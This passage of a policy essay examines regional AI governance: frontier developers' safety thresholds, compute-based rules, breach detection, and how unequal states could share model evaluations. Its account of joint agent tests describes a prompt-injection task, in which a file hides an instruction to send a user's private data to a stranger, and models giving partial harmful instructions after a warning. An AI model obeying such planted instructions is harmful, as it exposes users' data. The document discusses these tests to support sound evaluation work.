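A law that covers a developer does not necessarily give the regulator leverage over it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU's AI Act may cover models they never release. A small region could write the same rule, but a developer that sells nothing there would lose little by ignoring it.

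### Models change faster than standards

A compression test for toys can stay the same for years, but AI capabilities change much faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows this with results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic's newest model at the time completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025, 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April. The EU took more than three years after its first request for AI standards to publish one.

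AI certificates also go out of date sooner. A medicine's dossier describes a fixed substance, but a supplier can update an AI model overnight and keep its name. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an unchanged model can behave differently when it receives prompts that the certifier never tried.

A region could leave test details out of the law, as the EU did for toys, but experts would still have to agree on a test.

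### Company thresholds and the proposal to harmonize them

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger extra safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare the frameworks that three companies published between April 2025 and April 2026. Where a company has two thresholds for cyberattacks or for biological weapons, the table gives the lower one.

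| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | None | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI |
| **Google DeepMind** | Enough help to attackers to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, for actors with low to medium resources | AI progress "substantially accelerating" |
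| **OpenAI** | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

These differences mattered in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified its cyber capability as "High", added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The lack of a threshold does not prove that Anthropic was careless, since a company can restrict a model without one. But an outside regulator could not have relied on the companies' own thresholds to identify the more capable model.

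Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could exceed. To compare Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns harm, with OpenAI's, which concerns capability, they use

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts with a 2 percent chance of success and $1 million of harm each give $20 million. If a model raises the chance to 6 percent, it adds $40 million. Restricting access to the model would reduce this.

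They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year worldwide. This figure depends heavily on guesses about attack numbers and success rates, and it leaves out the help AI gives to defenders. They sensibly do not base the cyber threshold on it. Instead, a model would trigger extra safeguards if it completed the simulated attack at all, using fixed software and up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold.

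Under the proposal, one lucky run could still decide the result. To prevent this, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval it specifies, a single success meets that requirement. The number of attempts matters more. A model with a 5 percent chance of completing the attack would fail every attempt about 60 percent of the time in a test of ten attempts, but only about 8 percent of the time in a test of 50. Anterola and colleagues do require testers to set the number of attempts in advance.

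A threshold for biological weapons could not be set. AI companies use similar wording, but no single test covers the whole process from idea to attack, is still hard enough for the best models, and has been validated across companies. There are also almost no modern attacks to check an estimate against.

For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The paper checks this for Mythos Preview using Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well below the threshold. The calculation is easy to audit but cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration. The threshold is deliberately based on the least demanding reading of the three companies' commitments, which makes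 it easier to agree on but less protective.

No existing body can enforce any of these thresholds across companies. California's law, for example, penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum.

Governments can disagree even when measurement is fairly simple. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. The EU would therefore presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while the same model would fall below South Korea's threshold.

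### Breaches and weak links

A developer could skip a safety test without anyone noticing. Schwab and colleagues examined 127 prohibitions on AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that 56 percent specified no way to detect a breach. Most of the others relied on the regulated party to monitor itself or did not name a monitor. Only about eight named an independent monitor.

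Authorities already supervise many of the organizations that use AI, which may be why 90 of the prohibitions concern how someone uses AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. But these authorities can miss a serious AI failure if it involves none of the events they require organizations to report, which for a financial regulator may be data breaches, service failures and suspicious transactions. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

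The effects of weak checks also differ between applications and frontier models. If each state checks the loan software its own banks use, poor checks in one state mostly hurt that state's borrowers. But if every state accepts the others' certificates, suppliers can go to the weakest certifier. For frontier models, the weakest checks may be in a developer's home country outside the region, so helping every member improve its inspections would still leave the region exposed.

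### The case for working at another level

These differences give critics of regional AI rules a strong argument. Most developers are outside the region and the worst harms can cross any border, so a region is too small to make frontier AI safe. Regional rules also add to the existing frameworks and standards, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes firms as already unsure which ones they should follow. On this view, states might do better to use global standards, copy the EU or experiment separately.

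Wasi and colleagues argue for global standards under which AI systems would carry a machine-readable label with comparable figures on bias, energy use and the origin of data. Laws would still define what is acceptable. They point to software "bills of materials", lists of a program's components, which spread through US government purchasing requirements without a treaty. Labels are a promising way to reduce duplicated paperwork, but the three main measures do not cover dangerous capabilities, and regulators would not be obliged to accept the label.

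The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations, because countries and regions struggle to constrain AI alone. A global agreement that included the developers' home states would do more to constrain frontier models than a regional agreement in Africa or Southeast Asia, but it would be much harder to reach. The United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

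Copying the EU's AI rules saves drafting time, and exporters to Europe have to follow them anyway. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries apart from Peru had copied them, and that similar frameworks were still in draft in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill has since died, and Brazil's was still in committee in July 2026. Vietnam's law is a partial exception to this lack of imitation.

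Cost may be one reason. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns that Guatemala may need to invest heavily in technology and staff to comply with EU rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that developing economies will choose a regulatory model more for the cost of adopting it than for the quality of the rights it offers. A state can easily copy the text of the AI Act, but it would still lack the EU's staff and market.

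Crum prefers experimentation. When nobody knows which rules work, governments can try different ones, monitor the results and borrow what succeeds. This is a good reason not to fix detailed rules too early. However, experimentation requires governments to measure and share results, and a state with no AI specialists can run only limited experiments.

The critics are right that most regions should not write their own technical rules for frontier models. Their argument is weaker for applications, and even where it holds, states still need to agree on whose test results they will accept. A regional body can help them agree while using a global test method or EU definitions, much as East Africa recommends an ISO test for aflatoxin in maize.

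### Which earlier findings still apply

The product-standards cases are a good guide to AI applications. As with products, a certificate is worth little without competent assessors, and one agreement to accept test results is easier to manage than dozens of bilateral ones. But the New Approach applies only where experts can measure the hazard.

The medicines cases are relevant to both kinds of AI because expert judgement is scarce, but similar delays would do more damage in AI. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview in about 11 months. If national decisions took as long as they did for jointly reviewed medicines, a joint review of a frontier model would be out of date long before those decisions were made.

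The estimates of trade gains do not carry over to AI, because they come from goods, not online software. The tax disputes that broke East Africa's common roaming price are also a poor guide, because an AI safety test does not threaten a similar source of revenue. Governments may therefore find AI rules easier to sign, but they will not have phone bills or border records to check whether anyone follows them.

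## Proposals for sharing AI safety work among unequal states

Governments have found it easier to write AI rules than to test AI models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers for every indicator, with the top two tiers counting as "relatively stable arrangements". The cutoff date was 31 August 2026.

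| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |
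| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

The size of the gap between rules and testing depends partly on how the team defined its tiers. A country can reach the second tier for standards by adopting international standards unchanged, joining the committee that writes them and publishing a work plan. It reaches the same tier for deployment controls only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. The testing indicator, however, counts results that companies publish, so a country with a large AI developer can score well even if its government cannot test anything. The gap is therefore probably real, but the percentages are a poor measure of its size.

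The 13 high-income countries were clearly better prepared than the other 11. But only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are lower-middle or low-income, and none belongs to the EAC or ECOWAS. The team also recorded "no" whenever it found no evidence, which may understate how prepared governments that publish little are. So the assessment is least informative about the small, poor states that most need to share the work.

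Unequal states could share AI safety work in five ways. They could adopt one binding rule, agree on a minimum standard with later deadlines for weaker members, let a smaller group of states start first, test models jointly and rely on the results, or use standards and test results from outside the region.

### One binding rule or a common minimum

The EU has chosen a binding rule for AI. Its roaming caps are the best evidence that a binding rule can work, because one rule covered every pair of members. Qiao and colleagues count EU law in the scores of France, Germany and Italy, which shows how a single text can give several countries legal duties at once, though it does not give them testers. A weak state needs inspectors and legal powers by the same date as the richest member, so this arrangement burdens it the most. The arrangement fails when duties take effect before states have the means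 to apply them, as would have happened in the EU if it had not postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Some African experts also want rules with more force. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted specialists across the continent for a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It warns that frameworks without a clear, enforceable continental mandate may stall and let companies seek out the most lenient state. But it advises the UN to choose flexible frameworks over detailed, prescriptive rules. A binding text could meet both requests by requiring a safety test for certain uses and leaving the method to guidance.

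The Observatory also wants the UN to set enforceable minimum standards for AI. A regional body could adopt these standards and give its weaker members longer to comply. ASEAN's cosmetics agreement gives this idea some support, because the common system survived even though Indonesia switched to it three years late. But Indonesia's delay was not a planned extension, so the case doesn't show that such extensions help weaker members.

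A later deadline postpones a weak state's costs without reducing them. It helps only if the state uses the time to hire and train people, which may require outside money. The arrangement can fail if members keep extending the deadline or set the minimum so low that it changes nothing. If other members have to accept certificates from a state that does not yet meet the minimum, suppliers will go there for approval. Members should therefore start recognizing a state's certificates only when it meets the minimum, much as the EAC's duty to admit approved products begins only once states have aligned their testing methods.

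### A smaller group that moves first

The Observatory says global talks should build on the AI guidelines of six West African countries. Customs reform is better evidence for starting with a small group, because the reforms in both East and West Africa began with only some members.

A weak state loses nothing at first by waiting to join, but when it joins, it has to accept a text that others wrote, perhaps with tests that don't cover its languages or the way its hospitals use AI. If the founders are the states with the most experts, those that need help stay outside the longest. Two groups could also form and adopt incompatible rules. The southern African medicines scheme reduced the problem of late entry by letting states take part or observe before they had the staff to review medicines. An AI group could do the same, and publish its entry conditions at the start so that outsiders know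 what to prepare for.

### What the joint tests found

Qiao and colleagues recommend that states begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models together, and only gradually explore recognizing each other's results. Government institutes already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

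The new name reflects a focus on the science of measurement. The network does not approve models or enforce rules. In July 2026, members met in Seoul as the network completed its first best-practice guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best.

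After a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in 2024, the network ran two larger rounds of tests in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of chatbot safeguards. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Both reports name participants from every member except the United States.

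| | Safeguards in different languages | Agents: fraud and data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with published weights | A larger closed model and a smaller one with published weights |
| Languages | Ten, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Nine, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu |
| Test material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
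| Who ran the models | Singapore in all ten languages; Australia and Japan repeated one each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Main result | Results in other languages within about 10–15% of English | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% |

Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests in the agent exercise.

In the fraud and data leak tests, a task might ask the agent to find a fake passport, which it should refuse to do. Another might ask it to read a harmless-looking file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The pass rates are low, but an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete one, so they don't measure danger alone. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

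The more useful finding for a regional body is that the reliability of automated scoring varied by language. Singapore used other AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A region therefore cannot assume that a scoring system that works in English will work in its own languages. In the chatbot test, models answering in Kiswahili and several other languages sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions, which a careless judge could mistake for a refusal.

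This gives states with few engineers something valuable to contribute. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers in both tests and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the second, including phishing and impersonation. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. Nothing in the record shows that Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

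Poverty does not fully explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, because Canada has none either. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may omit some of their work. Still, of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, only Kenya's did not run models.

Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one category of tests, including the scoring. Each would also have its own access to models and computing power under written, multi-year terms, and the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. These conditions would make participants much more independent. But if every state in a region ran its own tests, the region would lose much of the savings from sharing. A cheaper compromise is to rotate the lead, much as the southern African medicines scheme shares out its assessments.

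### An invented example with twelve states

Suppose twelve states each need to evaluate the same AI model, and a full evaluation takes 400 staff hours. Working separately, they would spend 4,800 hours. Instead, two lead states could each do the full evaluation, so that they can check each other's work, and all twelve could then spend 40 hours each reading the results and making their own decisions. This would take 1,280 hours in total, saving 3,520. Each of the other ten states that repeats the evaluation because it does not rely on the results would reduce that saving by 400 hours.

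| Arrangement | Calculation | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every state tests alone | 12 × 400 | 4,800 |
| Two states test and all twelve rely on the result | 2 × 400 + 12 × 40 | 1,280 |
| Two states test, six rely on the result and six test alone | 2 × 400 + 6 × 40 + 6 × 400 | 3,440 |

Full reliance saves 3,520 hours. Each state that refuses adds 360 hours, because it spends 400 on its own test instead of 40 on a decision. Six refusals waste 2,160 hours, about 61 percent of the saving. If all ten of the other states refused, the total would be 4,880 hours, more than without cooperation.

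The saving is also unequal. Each lead state spends 440 hours, 40 more than if it had tested only for itself, while each of the others saves 360. The leads would have a reason to stop unless somebody paid them. The ten other states could make up for the extra hours by contributing the equivalent of eight hours each. This is a small amount, so the main difficulty would be collecting it.

States can add local testing and still keep most of the saving. If each of the ten other states spent 60 hours testing the model in its own language, the total under full reliance would rise to 1,880 hours, less than two-fifths of the time needed for separate evaluations. A region should therefore encourage states to test what the joint test missed and discourage them from repeating what it covered.

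These numbers may overstate the hours that joint evaluation saves, because some states may have no one who can understand a technical report in 40 hours. They also leave out a benefit to states with no testers. Those states could not do the full evaluation alone, so joint evaluation would give them a test they would otherwise never have had.

Joint medicines reviews pooled scarce experts but left companies waiting for national decisions. Some refusals to accept joint AI test results will be justified, for example if the test used an older version of the model or left out the main local use. A region could require a state that repeats a test to give its reason within a fixed time. The state would still make the decision, but it would be harder to repeat work out of habit.

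### Using outside results, and what institutes should share

A weak state's cheapest option is to adopt standards and test results from elsewhere. Eswatini's new AI centre plans to use international standards, and Zanzibar already saves work by accepting Tanzania's decisions on medicines. A state that does this still needs someone to judge whether a result applies locally. It also has little influence over which dangers or languages an outside institute tests, and little recourse if the institute changes its priorities.

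It may also receive too little information to use the result. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the network, and proposes sorting information by whether it could contain company secrets and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network for now |
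|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed test methods | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software | Early safety research and capability forecasts | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Test results after release | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Lessons about running an institute | | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

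The case for sharing is that companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to lenient countries. Institutes could also avoid duplicating each other's work and would have more reason to trust each other. The main argument against sharing is that attackers can use an institute's method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Companies may also stop cooperating with an institute that leaks their secrets, which is a serious problem if the institute cannot compel them. Thurnherr adds that some duplication is useful, since institutes that share everything may all use the same methods and miss the same problems.

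These are strong reasons for caution, but the proposal starts from British and American interests. It would freely share testing standards and software with a weak state, which cannot use them without testers. The state most needs a test result, and the reasons for it, before the model reaches its hospitals and banks, but Thurnherr would withhold both.

Canada's institute has since argued for more openness. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and techniques for getting around safeguards.

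States could reasonably rely on this. A state deciding whether its hospitals may use a model needs to know which version the institute tested, in which languages, with what safeguards switched on, and how uncertain the result is. It does not need the most dangerous test questions. It would still have to take some of the result on trust. A region could reduce that problem by having two or three vetted reviewers read the full file for all its members. An outside institute would find this easier to accept than sending the file to twelve governments.

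### What a regional secretariat would need

All five arrangements require someone to organize the work. A regional secretariat can do this without becoming a large testing laboratory, but it needs at least four things.

The secretariat needs a small permanent staff who can plan an evaluation and explain the result to national authorities. At the invented example's 800 testing hours per evaluation, four evaluations a year would take 3,200 hours, or roughly two full-time people. Translation, incident reports and advice to member states would require more. Member states could lend language reviewers, but the core staff need salaries high enough that they don't leave once trained, as Burundi's medicine reviewers did. With so few people, the secretariat should follow the French institute's advice, which UK AISI also summarizes. Evaluators should first ask what decision a test would inform and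 which results would change it, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

The secretariat also needs access to models and the computers to run them. It can start with models whose weights are public, as the network did in its multilingual test, because these require no permission. For closed models it needs written agreements that last several years, cover new versions and let it publish unfavourable findings. Staff alone are not enough. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Some useful work needs little computing power, though. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used only about 20 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips for a study of speech recognition in two African languages.

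A regional secretariat's budget should not depend on a single donor. The African Observatory on Responsible AI describes a cycle in which African initiatives start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse. All 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* announces $50 million for measures that include expanding Canada's AI safety institute. A regional secretariat could do much less work with much less money, but it would still need to pay for staff and computing every year. Compulsory contributions from members would be the safest base, with donor money for equipment and training. Fees from AI suppliers could help, provided that no supplier pays so much that the secretariat is afraid to criticize its model.

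The Observatory would rather strengthen and connect existing African bodies than create new regional ones. That would save money at the start and avoid another set of meetings, but only if the host body gives the work its own budget and staff.

Finally, the secretariat should publish a record of what each state does with each evaluation. The record should include the model version, the tests, the date the state received the result, its decision, and whether it relied on the joint work or repeated it, with the reason for any repetition. It should also include the date of the next review, since a new model version may make the old result useless. In the twelve-state example, the record would identify the six states that tested alone. If they all said that the joint test had left out their languages, the secretariat should change the test. If they gave no reason, it would be up to their governments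 to address the problem.
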